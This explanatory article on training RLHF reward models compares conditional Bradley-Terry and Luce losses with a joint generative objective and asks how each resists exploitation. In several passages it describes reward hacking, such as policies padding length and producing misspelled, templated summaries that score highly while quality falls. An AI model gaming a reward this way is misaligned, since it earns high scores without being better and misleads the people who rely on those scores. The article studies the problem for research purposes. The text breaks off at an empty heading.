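# Conditional and joint generative training of reward models from human preferences, and their resistance to exploitation

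## What is a reward model, and how can it be exploited?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x, y), which should be higher the more people would favour the response. Developers train reward models on human judgements and then use them in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods that adjust a language model so that its responses earn high scores. The language model being adjusted is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that maps situations to actions.

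*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that without a reward model, people would have to judge everything the policy writes. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained their policies on two million sampled responses, but used at most 60,000 human judgements to train their reward models. People made these judgements by choosing between responses rather than scoring them, because in early trials they had found it hard to give consistent fine-grained scores.

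Most reward models are converted language models. Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes the usual method, which is to add a small linear layer to a pretrained language model. This layer turns the model's internal representation of the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a single score.

### One example through the pipeline

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used posts from Reddit. In one, a nervous twenty-year-old man asks for tips on his first ever date, a bike ride to the beach the next day. The post is the prompt x, and the task is to summarise it in fewer than 48 tokens. One model's summary opens "Going on a date with a girl I met a few days ago". Another's opens "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach". If a labeller prefers the second summary, it is the chosen response and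 the first is the rejected response. Together they form the candidate set.

Training then adjusts the network until chosen responses tend to score above rejected ones, usually on the Bradley-Terry assumption that the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the two scores. The choice is treated as a probability because people disagree. In this project, labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. A reinforcement learning algorithm then generates new summaries, scores them with the trained network, and shifts the policy towards those that scored well.

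The candidates are drawn from the base distribution, q(y|x). In Ziegler and colleagues' simplest setup, q is the original language model. Stiennon and colleagues mixed several sources, including earlier policies and the Reddit users' own summaries. Most of the theory assumes a single q.

### Best-of-n data and best-of-n sampling

Here n is the number of candidates in a set and m is the number of comparisons in a dataset. The beach example is pairwise data, with n = 2, and the dataset that Stiennon and colleagues released has m = 64,832 such comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues used n = 4. Their labellers read a prompt once and picked the best of four continuations, which spreads the effort of reading the prompt over more candidates. Data with one winner out of n is called best-of-n preference data. It records that the winner beat the other n − 1 candidates but does not rank the losers.

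A full ranking contains more information than a single comparison. Lambert cites OpenAI's InstructGPT project, where labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt. Nine ranked responses yield 36 pairs, but these are far from independent because they share a prompt, and a reward model overfits if the developers shuffle them into the dataset as if they were unrelated.

Developers often discard part of a candidate set before training. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes two common ways of doing this. Some pipelines pair the winner with a random loser, and others pair it with the worst candidate, which may take an extra judgement to identify. Both methods produce training pairs, but these differ from ordinary pairwise data because the winner of eight candidates is typically a stronger response than the winner of two.

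In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses, a trained reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. No person takes part, unlike in the similarly named labelling procedure, though Pukdee and colleagues call both "Best-of-N sampling". Best-of-n sampling is a way of optimising against a reward model, and n can be far larger than the number of responses any labeller would read. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used values of n up to 60,000 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

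### The objective and its optimum

Reinforcement learning on r alone would let the policy drift anywhere. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

maximise over π:  E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ q(·|x)),

where the expectation runs over prompts x and over responses y that the policy π generates. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses from π, of log(π(y|x)/q(y|x)), which is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as π favours responses that are rare under q. The constant β > 0 sets the price of that movement. Here q does double duty as the source of the candidates and as the anchor of the penalty. That matches the simplest set-up of Ziegler and colleagues and is only roughly true where the candidates come from mixed sources.

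The policy that maximises this objective has a closed form:

π_opt(y|x) = q(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where the partition function Z(x) is the sum of q(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve the formula for r and substitute the result into the objective. For each prompt the objective becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_opt). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best one can do is to make it zero by setting π equal to π_opt.

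The optimal policy reweights the starting model's responses by the exponential of their scores, which makes it very sensitive to scores when β is small. If one response scores a point higher than another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. For Reddit summaries, Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.03, with scores scaled to a variance of one under the original model. A response that was originally a million times rarer than another then becomes equally likely if its score is 0.41 higher. That is less than half a standard deviation, and r could easily be wrong by that much.

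Real policies stop short of this optimum. In a test with a known reward function, Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap between the trained policy and the optimum after two million samples, though more training largely closed it. Best-of-n sampling optimizes even less strongly. Gao and colleagues compute its divergence from the starting policy as log n − (n − 1)/n, or 0.6 for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

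### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

A reward model fitted to a limited number of noisy choices will be wrong about some responses. The proxy reward is the score being optimised, and the gold reward is the more trusted score used to judge the result. Ideally the gold reward would be human judgement, but that is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and trained smaller proxies on its choices. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) did the same with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. The scores from such a model are correct only by assumption, but it can score any number of responses at every stage of optimisation.

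Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. In reward hacking, a policy exploits errors in the reward model to score highly without being better. Aouad and colleagues treat the terms as synonyms. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) instead describes reward hacking as high scores without improvement on downstream tasks, so nothing has to get worse. The distinction is worth keeping because a policy may pad its answers to raise its reward model score and still improve on balance for quite a while.

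Length is the classic example of a feature that a policy can exploit. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to make small edits that improved a summary, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. Their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model did so for 82.8% of the edits, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. For edits that improved a summary by shortening it, however, the reward model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. Some preference for length is legitimate, since a longer summary can cover more of the post. But the 14-point gap means that the reward model favours length more than people do, and a policy can exploit this by adding words that convey nothing.

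What happens when one pushes hard? Stiennon and colleagues optimised a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, with more and more freedom to depart from the starting model. Labellers liked the summaries better at first. Then quality fell, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preference. One post came from a man of 28 who wanted to learn gymnastics. The reference summary states this in 17 words. The overoptimised one takes twice as many and begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Posts about a landlord and a roommate produced the same template, with the same stubbornness, the same triple question marks and a closing plea for help. So length was part of it at most. The misspellings and the stock phrases must have scored well too, and it is unlikely that anybody would have thought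 of testing for them beforehand. (The length test used the project's later reward models, so it does not directly explain these samples.)

A policy can disappoint without reward hacking in this sense. Ziegler and colleagues trained one that learned to summarise by copying whole sentences, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers still preferred its output to the human-written reference summaries in 96% and 84% of comparisons, respectively. Their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and a copied sentence is quick to check. The reward model seems to have predicted the labellers well enough here. The fault lay in what the labellers rewarded, so fitting the network to the same choices in a different way would not have removed it.

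### Why accuracy on held-out pairs is not enough

A simple way to test a reward model is to set some comparisons aside and count how often it gives the chosen response the higher score. By this measure, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model of Stiennon and colleagues, trained on all their comparisons, began to approach the accuracy of a single human. But held-out pairs come from the same base distribution as the training pairs, so this test can miss errors on rare responses. Suppose q produces a certain kind of response once in a million draws. A test set of 10,000 pairs contains 20,000 responses, so on average it holds 0.02 of that kind. Measured accuracy will be the same whether the reward model scores such responses sensibly or absurdly high. But the optimum of the KL-regularised objective may put a great deal of weight on them, as the arithmetic for β = 0.03 showed.

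More data of the same sort does not remove the problem. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry loss recovers the true preference probabilities when a Bradley-Terry model can represent them, but only for pairs of responses that the data compares. Anything else depends on how the network generalises. Accuracy also measures only which response in a pair scored higher, while π_opt depends on how much higher. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" because developers train for correct classification of preferences but want a good policy.

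The direct remedy is to collect new comparisons of the policy's outputs after it has changed. Ziegler and colleagues did this continuously, retraining the reward model 19 times. It helped with summaries, but label quality became hard to control at that pace, and they recommended working in batches instead. Between batches, the reward model stays fixed, so the policy can still exploit its errors.

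### Two training objectives, and two meanings of "generative"

A reward model can be fitted to the same comparisons with either a conditional or a joint generative objective. The conditional objective maximises the probability of the person's choice given the candidate responses. The joint generative objective maximises the probability of the responses and the choice together, so the model must also assign probabilities to the responses. Pukdee and colleagues compare the two for pairwise data, calling them discriminative and generative. The difference could matter for exploitation because heavy optimisation leads to responses that are very rare under q, and only the joint objective requires a model of which responses occur. The definition alone does not establish whether this makes the resulting reward harder to exploit.

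In most current literature, "generative reward model" means a language model that writes out a judgement. In *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024), a language model is given a prompt and two answers and names the better one, in one variant after writing out some reasoning. Training the basic variant maximises the probability of the correct verdict given the prompt and both answers. This is a conditional objective by the definitions above, even though the model generates text. The variant with reasoning also takes the answers as given.

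Mahan and colleagues report that their judges match Bradley-Terry reward models on familiar data, at 73 to 74% accuracy, and beat them on unfamiliar data. Lambert's chapter, however, ranks such judges below ordinary reward models on benchmarks. Neither finding bears on the joint generative objective, because none of these judges had to model how the two answers were produced.

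## What does the conditional objective learn?

Maximising the probability of a person's choice requires a formula for that probability. Most reward models take it from a rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. Under this rule, every option has a positive strength, and a person picks an option with probability equal to its strength divided by the total strength of the available options. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces the use of the Bradley-Terry model in RLHF to a version of this rule.

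A network's score can be negative, so developers use exp r(x, y) as the strength. Leaving out the prompt x to save space, the probability that a person picks y_i from the candidates y_1, ..., y_n is

P(y_i | y_1, ..., y_n) = exp r(y_i) / Σ_j exp r(y_j),

a formula known as the softmax. Training minimises its negative logarithm, so each comparison contributes the loss

L = −r(y_i) + log Σ_j exp r(y_j).

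The first term favours a high score for the chosen response, and the second penalises high scores for all candidates, including the chosen one. The objective is conditional because neither term depends on how likely the candidates were to occur. With unlimited data, minimising it gives the choice probabilities closest in KL divergence to people's actual ones, among those that some score function can produce.

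For n = 2, with y_c the chosen and y_r the rejected response, the loss becomes

L = log(exp r(y_c) + exp r(y_r)) − r(y_c) = log(1 + exp(r(y_r) − r(y_c))) = −log σ(r(y_c) − r(y_r)).

This is the Bradley-Terry loss. Lambert notes that the last two forms both appear in the RLHF literature.

### A loss and its gradient in numbers

Suppose a reward model gives four summaries, A, B, C and D, the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1. A labeller reads A and B and picks B. The model gave that choice a probability of σ(1 − 2) = 0.27, so the loss is 1.31. The gradient is −0.73 for B's score and +0.73 for A's, so gradient descent pushes B's score up and A's down with equal force.

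Now the labeller reads all four responses and again picks B. The exponentiated scores are 7.39 for A, 2.72 for B, 1 for C and 0.37 for D, so B's probability is 2.72/11.48 = 0.237 and the loss is 1.44. The gradient of the loss with respect to a response's score is p − 1 if the response was chosen and p if it was rejected, where p is its softmax probability. Here the gradients are −0.76 for B, 0.64 for A, 0.09 for C and 0.03 for D. A, the rejected response with the highest score, receives 84% of the downward push, and D receives about 4%.

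### One softmax, a full ranking, or pairs

The softmax uses only the information that B was best. If the labeller also ranks the rest, giving, say, B, A, C, D, the Plackett-Luce model can use the full ranking. It treats the ranking as a series of Luce choices, first of the best of four, then of the best of the remaining three, and then of the better of the last two. This ranking has probability 0.237 × 0.844 × 0.731 = 0.146, and the loss is 1.92.

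Or one can split the judgement into pairs and add up their Bradley-Terry losses. A best-of-n choice gives n − 1 pairs and a full ranking gives n(n − 1)/2. The four treatments pull the scores of the example in noticeably different directions:

| Treatment | What the labeller supplies | Loss | Gradient for A | for B | for C | for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One softmax | B is best | 1.44 | 0.64 | −0.76 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
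| B paired with each loser | B is best | 1.75 | 0.73 | −1.12 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Plackett-Luce | B, A, C, D | 1.92 | 0.49 | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.34 |
| All six pairs | B, A, C, D | 2.24 | 0.56 | −1.12 | 0.12 | 0.44 |

The losses contain different numbers of terms, so their sizes are not comparable. Pairing B with each loser puts 11% of the downward push on D, compared with 4% under the softmax, even though the model already scored D well below B. The ranking changes the treatment of C and D most, because only the ranking compares them with each other.

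If Luce's rule holds, each pair taken from a ranking obeys the Bradley-Terry model on its own. When either y_i or y_j wins the set, the softmax denominators cancel, and the odds in favour of y_i are exp(r(y_i) − r(y_j)), whatever else was on the list. But splitting a ranking into pairs ignores the dependence between them. Four items give six pairs, whose outcomes could combine in 64 ways if they were independent, but only 24 of those combinations are rankings. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett-Luce model* (2023) therefore treats the split likelihood as a misspecified model, though one whose estimates should behave well in large samples.

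Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compare the true maximum-likelihood estimate with the split one for full rankings and a linear reward, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y). Here φ(x, y) is a fixed list of d features, which in practice might come from the last internal layer of a pretrained language model, and training fits only the d weights in θ. They prove that both estimates converge, with an error that shrinks like √(d/m) for m comparisons. The true estimate has the smaller variance as m grows. In simulations with three random features and up to 500 rankings, it also had the smaller error, and its lead was wider at n = 9 than at n = 4. Their error bound for finite m has an extra factor of n² for the true estimate, but they attribute this to a loose proof.

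The gain comes more from ranking the items than from listing more of them. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) studies a learner that chooses which items to show a judge and tries to find one that is nearly the best. The number of queries needed grows at the same rate for large sets as for pairs if the judge names only the winner, but it falls if the judge ranks the top few. This theoretical advantage does not always hold in practice. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) cites work by Lee, Yi and Oh in which splitting rankings into pairs took less compute and gave better empirical results than the Plackett-Luce likelihood on the same data.

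### When people do not choose by Luce's rule

Luce's rule implies that the odds between two candidates stay the same whatever else is in the set, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Choices among near-duplicates violate this property. Suppose 60% of labellers like detailed answers, 40% like concise ones, and they choose among two almost identical detailed answers and one concise answer. The labellers who like detail split evenly, so each detailed answer gets 30% of the choices and the concise answer gets 40%. Training with the softmax loss then gives the concise answer a score 0.29 higher than either detailed one, since log(40/30) = 0.29, even though most labellers would prefer either detailed answer in a direct comparison.

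Splitting the choice into winner-loser pairs gives the same wrong order, because the concise answer beats each detailed one by 40 to 30. Splitting full rankings into pairs would have put the detailed answers ahead by 60 to 40. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) attributes to the same assumption a reversal in which the learned reward ranks GPT-3.5's responses above GPT-4's, although a large majority of annotators prefer GPT-4's.

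Pairwise data avoid the duplicates problem, but people's pairwise preferences need not fit any single set of scores either. When they don't, according to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), which cites Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024), the optimum of the Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by how often they beat the alternatives overall. Suppose X beats Y in 55% of comparisons and Z in 55%, while Y beats Z in 95%. If labellers compare all three pairs equally often, Y gets the most wins and the highest score, although a majority prefers X to Y. Y ranks first because it beats Z so often. If the pool had no Z, or fewer comparisons against it, X could rank first, so the order of the learned scores depends on which responses the base distribution supplies.

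### An accurate estimate can still produce a bad policy

Even where Luce's rule holds exactly and the estimate converges, the trained policy can fail. Zhu and colleagues prove convergence in a measure of error that weights each direction in feature space by how much the compared responses differ along it:

error² = (θ_est − θ_true)ᵀ Σ (θ_est − θ_true),

where θ_est is the estimate, θ_true holds the true weights, and Σ is the average over the data of (φ(x, y) − φ(x, y'))(φ(x, y) − φ(x, y'))ᵀ. A weight that few comparisons bear on can be badly wrong and add almost nothing to this error. A policy that searches for the highest score may depend on exactly that weight.

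Their counterexample has one prompt and four possible responses. Two features matter, with true weights −1 and 0.1:

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| a2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 |
| a3 | (0, 0) | 0.0 |
| a4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

Labellers compare a1 with a2 in all but one of the m comparisons, and a2 with a3 in the remaining one. Nobody judges a4, the best response. Since a1 and a2 differ only in the second feature, the data determine the second weight very well. All the evidence about the first weight comes from the single comparison of a2 with a3. The worse response, a2, wins it with probability σ(−1) = 0.27, and in that case the estimated first weight is positive. The policy that picks the highest score then chooses a1 or a2, losing at least 1 in true reward. Zhu and colleagues show that the expected loss stays above 0.1 however large m becomes, because a3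 is still compared only once.

Their remedy is pessimism. Instead of using the best estimate of θ, one collects all the values of θ that are reasonably consistent with the data and judges each policy by the worst of them. For a linear reward this amounts to subtracting a penalty from the estimated score:

pessimistic score = θ_est·(φ(x, y) − v) − f · ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ(x, y) − v)‖.

Here f is the size of the confidence set, which shrinks like 1/√m, and v is the feature vector of some reference response. The reference is necessary because comparisons only reveal differences in reward, so uncertainty about a score has no meaning until one says relative to what. Zhu and colleagues suggest the most common feature vector in the data. (For data that leave some direction wholly uncompared, they add a small constant to Σ so that the inverse exists.)

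With a3 as the reference in the example, the norm for a4 is close to 1, so its penalty vanishes as m grows. The norm for a2 is √m, which cancels the shrinking of f, so its penalty never vanishes. If the confidence set contains the true weights, the pessimistic scores of a1 and a2 cannot exceed their true rewards of −0.9 and −1. The score of a4 approaches 0.1, so with enough data the pessimistic policy picks a4, which no labeller saw. In the paper's simulation of this example, with m from 10 to 500, the plain estimate converged but its policy stayed bad, while the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrank towards zero.

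The guarantee assumes coverage, meaning that the comparisons are sufficient to estimate accurately the rewards of the responses that the best policy would give. Bad responses do not need this coverage, so having only one comparison with a3 does no harm here. If the best response were the poorly covered one, pessimism would lower its estimated reward too. Even then, the pessimistic policy would do nearly as well as any other policy whose responses the data do cover.

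It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. Zhu and colleagues connect the mechanism, which resembles overoptimisation, to the experiments of Gao and colleagues. But they designed the example to make the policy fail, and the policy takes the highest-scoring response with no penalty for leaving the starting model. Their error bound for nonlinear rewards contains a term that does not vanish with more data, and they concede that the pessimistic algorithm may not be directly implementable for a neural network. They regard the usual regularisation towards the starting policy as a practical stand-in, but it is imperfect because a KL penalty depends on how rare a response is under q, not on how uncertain its score is. In the example, a4's score would be reliable even if a4 were rare under q.

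### What the loss leaves undetermined

Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the loss cannot determine that constant. This does not affect the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, because the constant appears in both the numerator and Z(x) and cancels. It does matter when comparing scores between prompts, for instance to find the prompts on which a policy does worst. If a response scores 3 on one prompt and another scores 1 on a different prompt, the Bradley-Terry loss gives no reason to think the first is better. The network's constant for each prompt comes from its initialisation and from the weights that prompts share.

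The same freedom exists within a prompt if the responses fall into groups that labellers never compare with each other. Each group then has its own arbitrary constant, and a response that appears in no comparison is a group of one. Even when groups are linked, the links can be weak. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, bound the error in an estimated score difference by treating the comparisons as an electrical network, in which each comparison is a resistor of one unit. Two responses that labellers compared directly 100 times have a resistance of 1/100 between them. Two responses connected only by a chain of four links, with 100 comparisons on each, have a resistance of 4/100. The part of the bound that is specific to the pair grows with the square root of the resistance, so it is twice as large for the chain. Another part depends on how well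 connected the whole graph is.

Both results assume that each response has its own freely adjustable score. A reward model instead shares weights across responses, so it also scores responses that nobody compared, often sensibly. But two networks with identical training losses can give such a response very different scores.

### Scores that grow without limit

The scale of the scores depends on how much people disagree. If they prefer A to B in 7 comparisons out of 10, the best-fitting difference is log(7/3) = 0.85. If they prefer A in 10 out of 10, there is no best-fitting difference, because any increase lowers the loss. The loss per comparison is 0.31 at a difference of 1, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. Statisticians call this separation in logistic regression, and the Bradley-Terry model is a form of logistic regression. Butler's *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry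 model* describes the result as estimated probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which no finite scores can produce.

Ford found in 1957 exactly when a unique finite estimate exists, once the free constant is fixed. His condition uses a graph with an arrow from one item to another if people preferred the first to the second at least once. As *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) sets out, this graph must be strongly connected, meaning that one can get from every item to every other by following the arrows.

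Three items are enough to violate this condition. Suppose labellers compare A with B ten times, and A wins 6 to 4. They also compare B with C ten times, and B wins every time. Arrows run in both directions between A and B, but only from B to C, so there is no way back from C. The estimate puts A above B by log(6/4) = 0.41 and sends C to minus infinity. If C then wins one further comparison with B, its score becomes finite, with B ahead of C by log(10/1) = 2.30 and A ahead of C by 2.71. The comparisons linked all three items even before C's win, so linking the items is not enough to keep the scores finite. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) gives the opposite case, in which an item wins all its comparisons and receives a score of plus infinity.

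Preference data for language models routinely violate Ford's condition. If each prompt comes with one labelled pair, the graph for that prompt is a single arrow, and a model that could score each response independently would make all the margins infinite. Shared weights prevent this only if they stop the network from ranking every training pair correctly. They do so in a small model when the labels are noisy, but a large model may memorise the noise. In practice, other things keep the scores finite. Lambert reports that developers usually train reward models for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting, and Zhu and colleagues assume an upper limit on the length of θ. Developers can also add a regularisation term to the loss.

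These limits do not come from people's preferences, but they set the scale of the scores, and the policy depends on that scale. Doubling every score has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β.

### Strong preferences make other predictions fragile

Trouble starts well before a probability reaches 0 or 1. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, asked how far a predicted preference moves when other preferences change slightly. Take three responses i, j and k, where the data compare i with k and k with j but never i with j. Score differences add up, so under the Bradley-Terry model the odds multiply: the odds of i over j are the odds of i over k times the odds of k over j. Written as probabilities,

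p_ij = 1 / (1 + (1 − p_ik)(1 − p_kj) / (p_ik p_kj)).

In the paper's example, people prefer i to k with probability 0.99 and k to j with probability 0.02. The odds are 99 to 1 and 1 to 49, so i should beat j with probability 0.67. Two reward models could match the second probability exactly and miss the first by about 1%, with one learning 0.9999 and the other 0.9801. The formula then gives i a 0.995 probability of beating j under the first model and 0.50 under the second. (The paper prints 0.96 for the first model, which does not follow from its formula, but this hardly affects the argument.) Near the original values, a small change in p_ik changes p_ij by more than 20 times as much.

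The effect arises because the logistic function is almost flat near 1. On a comparison that i wins, raising the predicted probability of that result from 0.99 to 0.9999 lowers the loss by only about 0.01, but the score difference has to double, from 4.6 to 9.2. Training therefore does little to constrain the size of large margins. Yet under the optimal policy, the extra 4.6 points multiply the odds of i against k by about 100 at β = 1, and by 100 to the tenth power at β = 0.1. Xu and Kankanhalli see a trade-off in which developers either model dominant preferences faithfully and accept fragile predictions elsewhere, or weaken those preferences to gain robustness.

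They also prove that the Plackett-Luce model with three or more items is less sensitive than the Bradley-Terry model, and *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* counts this among the theoretical advantages of rankings. But for Plackett-Luce, the theorem covers only how the probability of an entire ranking depends on the probabilities of other entire rankings. The probability that one response beats another is the same function of their scores in both models, so the example with i, j and k would not change under Plackett-Luce.

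To see whether trained language models behave this way, Xu and Kankanhalli fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. They used direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy to preference data without a separate reward model. In the data, the first animal was preferred to the second 99% of the time, and the rate at which the second was preferred to the third varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. No example compared the first with the third. The trained models' preferences swung from near 0 to near 1 after relatively small changes in the data, as the theory suggests they might. However, some of the large swings happened where the formula predicts no special sensitivity, and Xu and Kankanhalli suspect that the language model's existing biases and difficulties in optimisation were the cause. The experiment also tested policies rather than reward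 models, so the formula is better evidence for what happens to r itself.

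## What does a joint generative objective learn?

A joint generative objective assigns a probability to the candidates as well as to the choice, so it needs a model of how they arose. The simplest model picks a slot i from 1 to n uniformly at random and fills it with a draw from

p_r(y|x) = q(y|x) exp r(x, y) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is again the sum of q(y|x) exp r(x, y) over all possible responses. The other n − 1 slots receive independent draws from q. The response in slot i stands for the chosen response and the others for the rejected ones. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, derive a method for training language models from this same construction.

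Leaving out x again, the probability of the slot together with all the candidates is

P(i, y_1, ..., y_n) = (1/n) p_r(y_i) Π_{j≠i} q(y_j) = (1/n) · (exp r(y_i) / Z) · Π_j q(y_j).

The last step writes out p_r(y_i), which contains the factor q(y_i) that was missing from the product. Now only exp r(y_i) depends on which slot is i. By Bayes' rule, the probability of slot i given the candidates is therefore

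P(i | y_1, ..., y_n) = exp r(y_i) / Σ_j exp r(y_j).

This is the softmax of the conditional objective, but here Luce's rule follows from how the model generates the candidates instead of being assumed.

### The extra term

The joint probability is the probability of the choice given the set, multiplied by the probability of the set. In logarithms:

log P(i, y_1, ..., y_n) = [r(y_i) − log Σ_j exp r(y_j)] + [log((1/n) Σ_j exp r(y_j)) − log Z + Σ_j log q(y_j)].

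The first bracket is the conditional log-likelihood, and the second is the log-probability of the candidate set. If q is fixed, the sum of log q(y_j) does not affect training. The rest of the second bracket compares the average of exp r over the listed candidates with Z, the average of exp r over everything q might produce.

In real best-of-n data, unlike in this model, all n candidates come from q and the labeller then picks one. The average over the candidates is then an unbiased estimate of Z. Because the logarithm is concave, the expected logarithm of that estimate cannot exceed log Z. The extra term is therefore zero on average if all scores are equal and negative otherwise, so it penalises spread in the scores. Suppose q produces four responses equally often, with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1. For pairs of candidates, the extra term averages −0.29, and doubling every score takes it to −0.98.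 The conditional loss has no such penalty, which is why unanimous preferences could drive its scores apart without limit.

### Which scores each loss lowers

Without the parts that do not depend on r, the two losses are

L_cond = −r(y_i) + log Σ_j exp r(y_j),

L_joint = −r(y_i) + log Σ_y q(y) exp r(y).

The sum in L_cond runs over the listed candidates and the sum in L_joint over every possible response. The rejected candidates do not appear in L_joint at all. In the joint model they are ordinary draws from q, so if q is known they add nothing about r. (They become useful again as samples when one has to estimate Z.)

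For a network with weights θ, the gradient of the joint loss is

∇L_joint = −∇r(y_i) + Σ_y p_r(y) ∇r(y).

The conditional gradient has the same form, with the softmax over the listed candidates in place of p_r. Both losses therefore raise the score of the chosen response, but the conditional loss lowers scores only among the listed candidates, while the joint loss lowers the score of every response in proportion to p_r.

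In the earlier example, the labeller reads A, B, C and D, with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and picks B. Suppose q produces each of the four about a quarter of the time and, once in a million draws, a fifth response, E, which is gibberish. The network has not been trained on anything like E and gives it a score of 15. Then Z = 6.14, of which E contributes 3.27, and the gradients with respect to the scores are as follows.

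| Loss | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.64 | −0.76 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Joint | 0.30 | −0.89 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.53 |

E receives 60% of the downward push from the joint loss, although no labeller has read it. The conditional loss leaves it alone.

p_r is the optimal policy of the KL-regularised objective at β = 1, so the joint loss lowers the reward of each response in proportion to how often that policy would generate it. If an error in the reward model makes the policy generate a response more often, the loss also lowers that response's reward more strongly. This correction needs no new labels.

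That is a reason to expect resistance, but it can fail in several ways. The match holds at β = 1, and developers often optimise much harder, with a smaller β. If E's score were 10 instead of 15, its share of p_r would be only 0.8% and the joint gradient on it 0.008, but the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would still produce E practically every time. Exact training would eventually lower E's score, since people do not choose E, but the side effects of other updates to shared weights can easily outweigh such a small gradient.

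The joint loss also cannot distinguish gibberish from an excellent answer that q rarely gives. It lowers the reward for both until people choose them often enough to offset the decrease. Like any objective fitted to the same choices, it reproduces the labellers' mistakes.

### The optimum is a density ratio

Let p_+(y|x) be the distribution of the responses that people choose. For one prompt, the average joint loss is, up to a constant,

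−Σ_y p_+(y) log p_r(y) = entropy of p_+ + KL(p_+ ‖ p_r).

The entropy does not depend on r, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when p_r equals p_+. If r can be any function, the optimum is therefore

r(x, y) = log(p_+(y|x) / q(y|x)) + c(x).

The ideal reward is the logarithm of a density ratio, which measures how much more often a response occurs among the chosen responses than among draws from q. As with the conditional loss, the constant c(x) is arbitrary. Setting it to zero makes Z equal to 1, which simplifies what follows.

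With that choice, no response can have an ideal score above log n. For y to be chosen, at least one of the n draws must be y, which has probability at most n·q(y). So p_+(y)/q(y) is at most n, however noisy or biased the people choosing are. The limit on the score is 0.69 for pairs, 1.39 for sets of four and 2.08 for sets of eight. There is no lower limit, since a response that people never choose scores minus infinity.

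Pukdee and colleagues, in their paper on best-of-n data, give the exact ratio for a labeller who always picks the best candidate, assuming no ties. Let F⁻(y) be the probability that a draw from q is worse than y, and let F(y) = F⁻(y) + q(y). All n draws are y or worse with probability F(y)ⁿ, and all are strictly worse with probability F⁻(y)ⁿ, so

p_+(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

For four equally likely responses and n = 2, this gives the best one a probability of 1 − 0.75² = 0.44. Its ratio to q is 1.75 and its score is 0.56. If the best response were very rare, its ratio would be close to 2 and its score close to the limit of 0.69.

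The limit on r also constrains the optimal policy. For β up to 1, exp(r/β) is at most n^(1/β) and the policy's partition function is at least 1, so the policy can make a response at most n^(1/β) times as likely as it was under q. At β = 1 the policy reproduces p_+, as if a person picked the best of n responses every time. With pairs (n = 2) and β = 0.1, the factor is at most 1,024, so a one-in-a-million response rises to at most about one in a thousand. At β = 0.03 the limit is around ten billion, which is too large to protect against exploitation.

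All this describes the ideal target. A fitted network can give an unfamiliar response any score, as it did with E. The limit still exposes some errors. For sets of four, the ideal score can exceed log Z by at most 1.39. E's score exceeds it by 13.2, so for a jointly trained model that score must be wrong. But someone has to find E before they can check its score.

### Getting round the partition function

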